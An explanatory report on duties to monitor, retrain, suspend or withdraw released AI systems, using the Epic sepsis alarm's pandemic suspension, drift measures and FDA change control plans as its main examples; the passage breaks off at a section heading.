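# Retraining or Withdrawing AI Systems After Release: Duties to Monitor and Respond

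## What can change after an AI system is released, and who must respond

Post-release oversight of AI means monitoring a system once people have begun to rely on it, and changing or withdrawing it when it stops being lawful or accurate. A system here means a model, whose behaviour comes from numerical parameters (or weights) fixed in training, and the software around it. The provider, which develops and offers the system, shares this work with the deployer, such as a hospital or government agency, which uses the system in its own operations.

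An AI system can become unacceptable without being modified, because the rules it must follow can change. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI". A language model that drafts memos for an agency could have correctly written "artificial intelligence" the day before the order and violated official policy by writing it the day after. Dickey points out in *AI by any other name* that the order left existing legal definitions alone, so the model would presumably have to use the new term in ordinary prose and keep the old one when quoting a statute. Adding one line to the model's instructions would probably fix this, but few real cases are so easy to repair.

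### Four triggers

Four kinds of event can make it necessary to retrain or withdraw a released AI system: a new law, a new official policy, a change in the people who use the system or the people it is used to assess, and harm discovered during use.

A new law is the easiest change to anticipate, because legislatures debate in public and statutes usually take effect on a stated date. Suppose a state forbids insurers to set prices by credit history. A pricing model that uses credit history still predicts claims as well as before, but it is now illegal there, and new data will not make it legal. Someone has to remove the input, check that no other input stands in for it, and retrain the model, or else stop using it in that state. Keeping track of all the rules is harder. In 2025, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, held three workshops on monitoring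 with more than 250 participants. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which combines the workshops with a review of 87 papers, reports that some participants worried about the complexity of a changing policy landscape.

Official policy can change faster than legislation because an executive order or a regulator's guidance needs no vote in a legislature. It can be reversed just as quickly. The order on terminology is a trivial example, but changes in bank supervision can matter more. The OCC (2026), which supervises US national banks, published a framework for examiners who assess how banks use AI, with separate parts on performance monitoring and on risk from outside vendors. A bank whose credit model satisfied its examiner a year earlier may now face new questions about it.

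The people who use an AI system, or the people it is used on, can change after release without any announcement. A hospital may begin to take patients from another district, or teenagers may take up a chatbot built for office work, while the system keeps producing outputs with the same confidence. The two groups can change separately, since the people a benefits system scores may never use it themselves. One workshop participant remarked that knowing whether the users are children or doctors "changes the stakes". Engineers call a change in the data or the world "drift" when it makes a model's outputs less accurate or less fair. Someone can notice the decline only by comparing the outputs with correct answers, which often arrive late or not at all. A lender learns only after some years whether its borrowers repaid, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have.

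Harm in use differs from the other triggers because it may show that the system was never fit for the job, in which case newer data won't fix the problem. It also tends to be discovered outside the organisation responsible. In *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026) examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Internal monitoring had caught 24 of them, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and lawsuits had revealed the other 456 (95%). As they acknowledge, that share is surely too high as an estimate for all AI failures, because faults that companies find and quietly fix seldom reach a public database.

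The same study's other headline figure is less reliable. Internally detected incidents were about seventeen times more likely to show at least partial signs of the monitoring that the EU AI Act requires, but the comparison is partly circular because the monitoring score included how an incident was detected. The study's more useful finding is that 57.5% of the incidents led to some recall, suspension or removal, mostly after the harm and under outside pressure. This figure is rough because it comes from keyword searches of reports, but it suggests that withdrawing a system is fairly common once a failure is public.

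### The range of responses

The table runs from the lightest response to the heaviest, judged by the burden on the people who depend on the system.

| Response | Effect on the model | Effect on the people who depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep watching | None | They keep the system and bear the risk in the meantime |
| Patch around the model | The parameters stay the same; new instructions, reference documents or filters surround them | They keep the service, with some answers altered or refused |
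| Roll back | An earlier version replaces the current one | They lose recent improvements and may get old faults back |
| Retrain | Further training changes the parameters | They wait, then have to check a system that may behave differently throughout |
| Restrict | None | Some users, places or tasks lose the system |
| Suspend | None; the model sits idle | Everyone needs a substitute until the system meets the conditions for return |
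| Withdraw or recall | Supply ends; in a recall the provider also reaches systems already in users' hands | They need a permanent replacement or, in some recalls, a repair |
| Delete | The provider destroys the parameters, and sometimes the training data as well | Nobody can bring that model back |

The severity of a response depends little on how much it changes the model. Suspending a system can seriously disrupt a hospital ward without changing any of the model's parameters. Users may not notice a retraining that changes all of them.

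Patching appeals to providers because it is quick. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi, 2026) sorts 48 ways of adapting a trained model. Some change the model's parameters. Others change what the model reads before it answers, either through a written instruction or through retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and adds them to the request. The taxonomy excludes output filters because they do not modify the model. This is also their weakness as a remedy, since the model still produces the bad answer, the filter has to catch it every time, and anyone who reaches the same model by another route gets no protection.

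Rollback works well when an update caused the problem and the provider has kept the previous version. It is almost useless when the law or the population has changed, because the earlier version is even more out of date.

Retraining is the natural response to drift, but it is slow and can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses old abilities as it learns new ones. A provider that retrains a model to fix its results for one group therefore has to test its results for everyone else again. Small changes need testing too. Afdideh and colleagues point out that knowledge editing, which alters particular facts stored in a model, needs hardly any computing but can substantially change how the model behaves. A rule that measures a modification by the computing power it used would miss such changes.

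A provider facing a grave harm may have to suspend a system first and repair it afterwards, because retraining takes longer than switching it off. Whether suspension makes anyone safer depends on the fallback that does the job while the system is off, such as an older model, a simple rule or a person. If the clinicians who used to do the job have left or lost practice, suspending a medical system can harm patients too, and someone should weigh that harm against the harm from the faulty model. Restriction avoids some of the harm of suspension by keeping the system running where it still works, provided the deployer can tell where that is. The legal meanings of withdrawal and recall vary, and in US product law a recall may be no more than a repair. Deletion is the most drastic response because it rules out return or reuse, but it can also destroy evidence that investigators might want.

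### Providers, deployers and the off switch

The party that sees a problem often cannot fix it. The provider has the parameters, the training data and the earlier versions, so it is normally the one that can retrain the system or roll it back. But it does not see the consequences of the system's use. It may know that a hospital sent ten thousand queries last week without knowing which patients fell ill. Rao and colleagues, citing earlier research, write that a developer does not know how people use its model unless a deployer monitors that use, or collects the information from its own customers, and shares it.

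The deployer sees the system's effects directly and knows its patients or claimants and the local rules. But it usually cannot inspect the model's internals, and may not even know that the vendor has changed the model. Workshop participants complained about having to keep up with vendors' rapid releases and check each new feature against policy before using it. A deployer can add instructions or filters, narrow the system's use, or stop using it on its own authority. If it trains a purchased model further on its own data, it gains some ability to correct the model, and may take on a provider's duties under the EU AI Act.

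Providers and deployers can find it hard to share what they know with each other. Activity logs may contain personal data that nobody can lawfully share without consent, and providers have often promised business customers confidentiality. Participants also noted that there is no incentive to report incidents. When employees put work questions to a chatbot through a personal account, their employer is in effect a deployer without knowing it.

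How much a provider can do also depends on where the model's parameters are stored. A hosted model's parameters stay on computers the provider controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The provider can switch the model off by disabling it in its interface or refusing customers' access keys. Engineers can do this in minutes, though the decision may take weeks. The provider can roll back or restrict the model the same way, and the change reaches every customer at once. This helps safety, but a deployer may learn of a suspension only when its software stops responding.

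A downloaded model, also called an open-weight model, is a set of files. Anyone with a copy and suitable hardware can run it, copy it again or train it further without contacting the provider. The provider can take down the original page, publish a warning and offer a corrected version, but it cannot disable existing copies. One workshop participant called such models "impossible to retract". The provider does not receive the logs either, so it is less likely to learn of harm or a change in users. Only the people running each copy can shut it down, and a government that wanted the model gone would have to find them and persuade or compel each one. This is partly an attraction for deployers, since no vendor can suddenly take the system away, but it also leaves them solely responsible for noticing when the system should be stopped.

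### The voluntary baseline in the United States

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework*, released in January 2023, is a voluntary guide for organisations that build, buy or run AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) groups the recommended outcomes under four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Several apply after release. Under Measure 2.4, organisations monitor how the system and its components behave in production. Measure 3.1 covers the people and methods needed to track unanticipated risks. Manage 4.1, the most detailed provision, recommends a monitoring plan that includes user input, a way to appeal or override the system's results, incident response and decommissioning. Govern 1.5 covers who reviews this work and how often, and under Manage 4.3 the organisation tells affected communities about incidents and errors.

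Manage 2.4 is the central provision on switching a system off. Under it, an organisation should have mechanisms, and people who know they are responsible, to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with its intended use. Under Govern 1.7, phasing a system out should not itself increase risk, which in practice means having a fallback. Under Govern 6.2, deployers should also have contingency plans for the failure of high-risk systems that they get from others.

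These provisions do not specify an error rate that should trigger action or a deadline for acting. Manage 2.4 also covers deactivation only for systems that depart from their intended use. It therefore leaves out the insurer's pricing model from the earlier example, which still works as intended when the law makes it illegal. Under Govern 1.1, organisations should understand and manage their legal obligations, but NIST did not connect this to the provision on deactivation, so organisations that follow the framework have to make that connection themselves.

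The City of San José's *AI Incident Response Plan*, for example, turns the framework into procedures. It is a template for a public agency that also draws on NIST's guide to computer security incidents. The plan covers preparation, detection, containment, "eradication and recovery", and a review afterwards. This vocabulary comes from dealing with intruders and fits model drift awkwardly, since there is no intruder to remove.

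NIST is revising its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), partly because of official policy. According to the notice on the framework, the White House told the agency in its July 2025 AI Action Plan to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. A deployer that based its monitoring plan on the 2023 text may have to update the plan for the same sort of reason it might have to update a model.

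The agency's newer work mostly describes what remains unsettled. Rao and colleagues divided monitoring after release into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays up, how people interact with the system, security, compliance with rules, and large-scale effects on society. Compliance monitoring, which would cover a new law or policy, was among the kinds that received the least attention in both the workshops and the literature. Participants said it was unclear what to do once monitoring found an anomaly, and one asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" They also wanted thresholds that would trigger a review or a correction.

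Later in 2026, the emphasis moved towards response. In October, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) set out ten voluntary practices for incidents with AI agents, including having a way to stop an agent quickly. On 2 November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people. Its list of future work includes clarifying how responsibilities are divided among developers, deployers and users.

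## A hospital sepsis alarm when the patients changed

NIST's voluntary guidance does not specify how badly a system must perform before someone switches it off. In April 2020 the University of Michigan's hospital had to make that judgment about an alarm that monitored patients for sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Sepsis can kill within days and early antibiotics improve the odds of survival, so hospitals want to detect it before it is obvious to bedside staff.

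The alarm was the Epic Sepsis Model, made by Epic Systems, a large US supplier of electronic health records. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Version 1 multiplies values from the patient's record by fixed weights, adds them up and converts the total into a score from 0 to 100, which it recalculates every 15 minutes. In the studies of version 1 below, a score of 6 or more counted as an alarm.

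Michigan stopped the alerts between three and four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient. Nurses had reported alert levels that "felt untenable", according to Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, blamed a change in the patients. Before 2020, fever in a hospital patient was a fairly good sign of bacterial infection. By April 2020, the wards were filling with patients whose fevers were caused by a virus.

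The chair of the committee that made the decision co-wrote the letter, so its explanation comes from people involved in that decision. The letter contains no measurements. It describes the alarm as decommissioned, but Michigan was sending alerts from version 1 again by 2024, so the alarm was suspended rather than permanently withdrawn.

Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, checked the nurses' impression against records from four health systems, counting at most one alert per patient per day. Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case, 953 of 10,159 patients triggered an alert on an average day, or 9%. Three weeks after it, 1,363 of 6,634 did, or 21%. The percentage rose partly because hospitals had cancelled elective surgery and the patients who remained were sicker. If none of the missing patients would have triggered an alert, their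 absence alone would have raised the share from 9% to about 14%. But their absence could not have increased the daily number of alerts, which rose by 43%.

Wong and colleagues' count of alerts confirms that the burden on staff grew. They did not measure whether the alerts were right, so it is unclear whether the model had become less accurate. They also point out that even an accurate alert might have been of little use, because hospitals had designed their sepsis routines for bacterial infections.

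### A weak model before the pandemic, and its replacement

The best evidence on version 1 comes from before COVID-19. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) examined 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 Michigan patients between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays (7%). The model missed 1,709 of these cases (67%), although it raised an alarm in 18% of all stays.

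Its AUC was 0.63. The AUC is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis above one who does not, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. The alarm's most serious weakness was that it added little to what doctors already knew. It went off in 6,971 hospital stays but picked out only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, or about one potentially useful catch for every 38 stays with an alarm.

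Epic had reported much better results. The dispute was largely about what counts as sepsis, and one of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis", according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. In the researcher's view, Epic's definition relied on billing codes, which are imprecise about whether and when a patient became septic. Version 1 also used antibiotic orders as a predictor. Doctors who order antibiotics often already suspect an infection, so the model's predictions partly reflected that suspicion.

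Epic released a reworked model, version 2, in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, which are many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 clinical definition of sepsis, and each hospital can train it further on its own records. Three evaluations appeared in 2026: *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues), *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues), and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues). The table compares them with the 2021 validation.

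| Study | Version | Sample | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wong and colleagues, 2021 | 1 | 38,455 stays, Michigan | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Wong and colleagues, 2026 | 2, trained locally | 227,091 encounters, four health systems | 0.82 to 0.92 | 60% | 13% to 26% |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2, trained locally | 198,494 encounters, Mass General Brigham | 0.89 | 82% | 11% |
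| Tuttle and colleagues | 2, as supplied | 31,951 stays, Tufts Medicine | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The last two columns depend on where each study set the alarm threshold, so they are only roughly comparable between rows. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues compares the two versions most fairly because it ran both on the same patients. With the threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 7% to 14% of version 1's alarms were correct, and version 2 did better at every site. The threshold needed to catch 60% ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, so a hospital that copied another's could have set its own far too high or too low.

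Version 2's published results still make it look more accurate than a nurse would find it. The usual method judges only each patient's highest score before sepsis began, or the highest of the whole stay if it never did. When Tuttle and colleagues also judged the predictions hour by hour, the AUC fell from 0.86 to 0.62, and only about 4% of alarms were right, or 24 false alarms for each true one. The results also depend on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 from the same scores under three standard definitions. None of the three evaluations tested whether patients fared better with the alarm than without it.

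### Three kinds of drift

X is all the data the model receives about a patient, and Y is the outcome, here sepsis or no sepsis. P(Y | X) is the probability of sepsis in a patient with given data.

- Drift in the inputs, or covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y | X) stays the same. The hospital admits more 80-year-olds, but an 80-year-old with a given set of readings is as likely to have sepsis as before.
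- Drift in outcome rates, or prevalence shift: P(Y) changes while P(X | Y) stays the same. Sepsis becomes rarer, but septic patients look just as they used to.
- Drift in the relation between inputs and outcome, or concept drift: P(Y | X) changes because the same readings now mean something different.

Changes in outcome rates and changes in the relation between symptoms and outcomes overlap a little, because a given fever is less alarming when sepsis is rare. But a pure change in rates multiplies every patient's odds of sepsis by the same factor, so the ranking of patients stays the same. The hospital can then correct the risk estimates by recalibration, which adjusts the scores without changing the rest of the model. If fever now distinguishes patients with sepsis better or worse than before, the ranking is wrong too, and the model needs new weights. Afdideh and colleagues note that finding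 them usually takes labelled data, meaning records in which someone has established who had the condition.

A fall in the sepsis rate can make an alarm much less useful even if the model doesn't change. Suppose a model catches 60% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 85% of other patients (its specificity).

| Per 1,000 patients | Sepsis rate 7% | Sepsis rate 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 70 | 30 |
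| Correct alarms (60% of them) | 42 | 18 |
| Patients without sepsis | 930 | 970 |
| False alarms (15% of them) | about 140 | about 146 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 42 of 182, or 23% | 18 of 164, or 11% |

The alarm becomes twice as bad for the nurses, even though the model is exactly as good at telling patients with sepsis from those without it. The actual figures at Tufts are close to those in the right-hand column, with a sepsis rate of 3.3%, a sensitivity of 62%, a specificity of 87.6% and 14.5% of alarms correct. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about 27% of alarms would be correct in a hospital where 7% of patients had sepsis.

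The same arithmetic suggests that patients' readings had changed in 2020, because a change in how common sepsis was does not explain the increase in alarms well. In the example, rarer sepsis slightly reduces the number of alarms. Before the pandemic, version 1 raised an alarm in 33% of stays with sepsis and 17% of stays without. Even if every patient had become septic, the share with an alarm would have risen from 18% to 33%, which is less than double, whereas in the 24 hospitals it more than doubled. The comparison is rough because one study counted stays and the other counted days.

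The inputs therefore almost certainly drifted, because the wards were emptier, the patients were sicker and there was a new disease. The relation between the inputs and sepsis very likely drifted too, for the reason Finlayson and colleagues gave, but nobody has published the measurement that would prove it, such as the rate of bacterial sepsis among feverish patients in 2019 and in April 2020.

It is unclear how the rate of sepsis changed. Shappell, Klompas and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality*, found presumed bacterial sepsis in 7.1% of stays at five Massachusetts hospitals and COVID-19 sepsis in another 1.5%. These are averages from March 2020 to November 2022, so they don't show what happened in the first weeks. The rate also depends on whether viral sepsis is counted. If it is, an alarm for a COVID-19 patient with failing organs is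 correct, but it is not much help to a team whose response is to start antibiotics.

### How a hospital can detect drift

Comparing recent inputs with older ones is the quickest check, because it doesn't require knowing who turned out to be ill. A common measure is the population stability index. An analyst sorts patients into bands, for example by temperature, and calculates

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

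where pᵢ is the share of patients in band i during a reference period, qᵢ is the share now, and Σ means adding up the results for all bands. The index is zero if nothing has moved. By a rule of thumb, analysts look into values above 0.1 and treat values above 0.25 as a large shift. The same formula works on a model's outputs. With two bands, patients who triggered an alert and patients who did not, the figures from the 24 hospitals give an index of about 0.1. A surge that nurses found untenable would barely have reached the first warning level. The index measures how far a distribution has moved, which is a poor guide to how much trouble the movement causes.

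Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, tried a more elaborate version on 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals. Their model predicted death within two weeks. They compared its outputs for recent and earlier patients, using a statistical test of whether two samples come from the same population. The test found no shift when they treated the pandemic as one long period, but it found one in April 2020, during the first wave, when they moved a 14-day window through the data. It also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, and these changes coincided with a marked loss of accuracy for patients with respiratory disease. An upgrade to a third blood test made no detectable difference.

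Input checks also raise false alarms. While looking for test data for *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) examined 590,000 card transactions. Although 190 of the 428 inputs had shifted significantly, Dasari found no consistent loss of accuracy in detecting fraud. A shift in the inputs is a reason to investigate, but retraining at every shift would waste a lot of effort.

Calibration checks compare predicted risks with what happened. If a model gives 200 patients a 10% risk, about 20 of them should develop sepsis, and if 40 do, the model is underestimating the risk. Epic's score must be converted first, because a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. Dutta and colleagues rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 and found an average gap of 0.05 between predicted and observed risk under the Sepsis-3 definition. They considered calibration better under this definition than under the other two, but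 five percentage points is a large gap when only 2.9% of patients have sepsis.

A failed calibration check does not show what kind of drift caused it. The review *Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work by Roschewitz and others in which mistaking input drift for drift in outcome rates led to a recalibration that could make the estimates worse.

Overall accuracy can also hide large differences between groups. At Tufts, version 2 caught 35% of sepsis cases in patients under 34 and raised false alarms for 1% of those without sepsis. In patients over 69, it caught 67% of cases but raised false alarms for 32% of those without sepsis. If the hospital began to admit more older patients, false alarms would increase even if the model performed the same as before within each age group. Results by subgroup would show the hospital that its patients had changed, whereas a single overall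 figure would make the model appear to be failing.

Calibration and accuracy checks have to wait for outcomes, which can take a long time. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests tracking an earlier event as a stand-in. For example, a hospital whose model predicts 30-day survival could track how well it predicts five-day survival and treat a drop in performance as a warning. At Michigan, the nursing staff detected the problem first and complained within weeks. Finlayson and colleagues recommend making such reports easy and telling the person who complained the result. This requires few resources and would probably have caught the Michigan problem sooner than most statistics.

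### Why an alarm spoils its own training data

A hospital may retrain its alarm on recent records to correct for drift, but an alarm that works changes those records. Suppose 100 patients show a pattern that leads to septic shock in 40 of them if nobody acts. The alarm goes off for all 100, doctors treat them early, and only 20 go into shock. The records now show a 20% risk for this pattern. They understate the risk without early treatment, and do so more as the alarm and treatment improve. A model retrained on them will score such patients lower, so some will no longer trigger an alarm and doctors may treat them too late.

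Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, call such a model a victim of its own success. They also describe the opposite loop. Suppose a hospital withholds an artificial lung from patients whose predicted survival is below 10%. A model gives one group of transplant patients a 9% chance, so they don't get the machine, and they die. After retraining on those deaths, the model puts the group's chances at zero. It looks perfectly accurate, and nobody would learn that better machines could now have saved some of those patients.

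Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, simulated the first kind of distortion. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the measured sensitivity was off by about 40% and the measured share of correct alarms by about 65%, although the model's real performance had not changed. A hospital relying on those figures might withdraw a model that was saving lives.

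Sepsis data can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Under the automated version of Sepsis-3, a patient counts as a case only if someone ordered a culture and gave antibiotics. If an alarm prompts a doctor to order both for a patient whose organs are failing for some other reason, the records show a sepsis case that the model correctly predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 study that this may have inflated version 2's accuracy. They think the effect was small, because sepsis rates stayed level after the switch and all four sites had already been using alarms from version 1.

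The cleanest remedy is to withhold alerts for some randomly chosen patients and track their outcomes, but once doctors rely on an alarm, this may put those patients at risk. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating how much treatment reduces the risk, then using that estimate to reconstruct what would have happened without the alerts. The method worked well in their simulations, but it assumes that the hospital has recorded everything that influences both treatment and outcome. It also applies only to models that make a single prediction per patient, whereas Epic's makes one every 15 minutes. For now, a hospital that retrains a sepsis alarm should at least record which patients triggered it and what staff did next. Data from periods when the alarm was silent are also useful, because they show what happens without it.

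### When to retrain and when to switch off

A hospital, or a vendor acting for it, should retrain a model when

R > T + V + E

Here R is the harm the new version is expected to prevent among patients the current version fails, T is the cost of training, V is the cost of validation, and E is the harm from new errors on patients the current version handles well. The hospital should switch the model off when the best available version does worse than the fallback, which for a sepsis alarm is usually the clinicians' own judgement. A retrained model becomes available only after it passes its tests, so the hospital often has to decide whether to switch off the current model before a replacement is ready.

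All the terms have to be in the same unit, which is hard because someone must decide how many needless alarms are as bad as one missed case. Training and validation also take more than computer time. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 encounters to train version 2 locally, then ran the model for five and a half months with the scores hidden from staff before considering whether to use it. Some regulated products also need permission for the change.

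Recent research suggests that people who update models tend to underestimate E. In *BRIDGE*, Sunaryono (2026) studied the common practice of accepting any update that scores better on validation data. Across five collections of tasks, 12.5% to 25.6% of the updates accepted this way were no better, or were worse, on fresh data. The main cause is that developers try many candidates and pick the one with the highest score, which is partly due to luck. When the apparent improvement was half a percentage point or less, 38% to 64% of updates were false improvements, compared with at most 4% when it was above two points.

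Sunaryono's stricter test divides the data into three parts, chooses an update using two of them and tests it on the third, repeating this until each part has been used once for testing. It then recalculates the gain on thousands of random resamples and accepts the update only if a pessimistic estimate of the gain still meets a minimum. This cut the share of false improvements to 1.7% or less. The test will also reject some real improvements, which is reasonable if each replacement disrupts a ward.

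An update can improve a model on average and still harm some patients. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, used 78,475 emergency visits to simulate adding laboratory results to a model that ranks patients by their chance of admission. The new version caught more of the patients who needed admission overall, but it ranked patients who had not yet had a blood test lower. Of the untested patients who needed admission, 4.2% were in the top fifth of the list, compared with 18.8% after ordinary retraining on the old inputs. The same happened at a second hospital. Setting separate alarm thresholds for tested and untested patients fixed most or all of the problem with almost no downside, but a hospital would have to check the untested group separately to know it needed them.

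In *When to retrain a machine learning model*, Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025) weigh the cost of retraining against the cost of mistakes using the ratio α = c / (eN), where c is the cost of one retraining, e the cost of one mistake and N the number of predictions per period. Over T periods, the best schedule contains at most T − √(α / L) retrainings, where L is the most that one more period of data can change the error rate.

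Suppose a hospital makes 1,000 predictions a month, puts the cost of a mistake at $100 and would pay $50,000 to retrain, so that α is 0.5. If a month's newer data changes the error rate by at most 0.4 percentage points, the limit on retrainings in a year is 12 − √125, or about 0.8. Because this is less than one, the hospital should not retrain. If the change could reach five percentage points, the limit rises to almost nine and retraining may be worthwhile, though the formula gives only a ceiling. Its weakness in medicine is that it assigns every mistake the same cost, when a missed case of sepsis does far more harm than a needless alarm. Regol and colleagues also found that systems which retrain whenever they detect drift do so far too often when retraining is expensive. Their method, which forecasts how old and new models will perform and allows for the uncertainty, did better on seven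 datasets.

Dasari's results support the same conclusion. In 3,933 simulated runs with a limited number of retrainings, models that stayed frozen between retrainings were more accurate when retrained on a fixed schedule than when retrained in response to alarms. In the artificial data, the schedule's advantage was about 9 percentage points after a sudden change and 10 to 16 after a gradual one. Alarms based on the error rate used up their retrainings on random noise before anything had changed, and a statistical drift detector missed gradual change. Alarms did better only when conditions switched back and forth. The choice of policy made little difference when a model updated itself slightly after every case.

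A hospital should be careful with these findings, because the simulated models were given the right answer immediately after each prediction, which doesn't happen in hospitals. The old model also kept running while its replacement was being prepared, so Dasari's study didn't test switching a model off, which is what Michigan did.

Subasri and colleagues report that updating a model in response to drift helped during COVID-19. The pathology review gives the gain as 0.44 in AUC over a model left unchanged. Since AUC cannot exceed 1, the unchanged model could have scored at most 0.56, close to guessing. Either the pandemic had made that model nearly useless or the figure is not an ordinary difference in AUC, so it is a poor basis for predicting what another hospital would gain.

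### What the rule would have recommended at Michigan

Michigan could not realistically retrain the alarm in April 2020. Epic's customers had version 1 with fixed weights, and local training arrived only with version 2. Even with access to the weights, Michigan had less than a month of data from COVID-19 patients to train on. An earlier version would not have been trained on COVID-19 patients either. Michigan could either keep using the existing alarm or have doctors and nurses work without it.

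In the pre-pandemic validation, the alarm flagged 183 patients with late or missing antibiotics in about ten and a half months, or about 17 a month. As a rough estimate at those rates, switching it off could have delayed or prevented treatment for at most 17 patients a month, and probably fewer, because staff do not act on every alarm. Leaving it on meant extra alarms when nurses had the least time for them. Each one could take a nurse away from another patient, and some would have led to antibiotics for people with a virus.

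On this evidence the suspension looks right, though nobody counted the patients it helped or harmed. Recalibrating the model or raising its threshold could have reduced alarms, and might have been worth trying if the model still ranked patients soundly by risk. Finlayson and colleagues' explanation implies that it did not, because the relationship between fever and sepsis had changed.

What happened before and after the shutdown is harder to justify under the rule. The model offered one potentially useful catch for every 38 stays with an alarm, so it may have been worse than its fallback in 2019 as well, when no surge prompted anyone to check. Michigan later brought version 1 back and kept it until November 2024, two years after version 2 came out. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1, according to the 2026 study by Wong and colleagues. Version 2 did better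 at all four hospital systems that compared the two, so organisations still using version 1 need a good reason to wait, such as the cost of local training and testing. They also need evidence that either version is better than no alarm, which accuracy studies can't provide.

Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues observe in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023) that every prediction model has an expiration date, usually implicit. A hospital could make it explicit by setting a date on which the alarm is switched off unless someone shows that it still does better than the staff alone.

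### When policy changes and the patients do not

The US formula for kidney function became unacceptable because the medical profession changed its mind about what such a formula should take into account. Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A formula in wide use from 2009 multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which made the kidneys look healthier. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new version without race. A drift detector would have found nothing, because patients' kidneys had not changed.

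Replacing the formula helped future patients, but the old results had already affected people's places in the transplant queue. Patients who are not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time once their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below. A Black patient whose result would have been 18 without the multiplier got 20.9 with it, and so gained no waiting time. From January 2023, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the national waiting list, required hospitals to identify Black candidates whose waiting time the old formula had delayed and apply to have it backdated. This correction was possible because a patient's place in the queue still affects when they get a transplant. Michigan could do nothing similar for a patient whose sepsis the alarm had missed in 2019.

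## US medical devices: retraining approved in advance

A company that wants to retrain a medical device already on the US market usually has to ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first, whereas Michigan could switch off its sepsis alarm on its own authority. The FDA regulates software as a device if its purpose is to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, although Congress has exempted some software that advises clinicians and lets them check the basis of the advice. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, reports about 1,450 authorised AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

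Most of these devices reached the market through 510(k) clearance, in which a company shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence. Either way, the FDA evaluates the device at one point in time and expects it to stay much the same afterward. A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally requires another 510(k) or, for a device with premarket approval, a supplement to the original application.

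This works well enough for a hip implant, but companies retrain a model to change how well it works, so each correction for drift can require a new application. That makes retraining more expensive, and patients keep the old model while they wait. *AEGIS*, a paper on governing medical AI after release, reports that companies generally lock their models once they have authorisation. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* describes the same practice in the European Union, where the cost of reassessment often leads companies to sell a model that never changes.

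A predetermined change control plan (PCCP) lets a company get permission for changes in advance. The company submits the plan with its application for the device, and if the FDA authorises both, the company can later make the listed changes without applying again. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022. The agency issued final guidance on AI devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), in December 2024 and a new version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the August version and describes the same three-part plan and worked examples as the December version. Plans are optional, as agency staff stressed in a webinar on the *Final Guidance* (2025), but a company that has one must follow it.

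### What a plan contains

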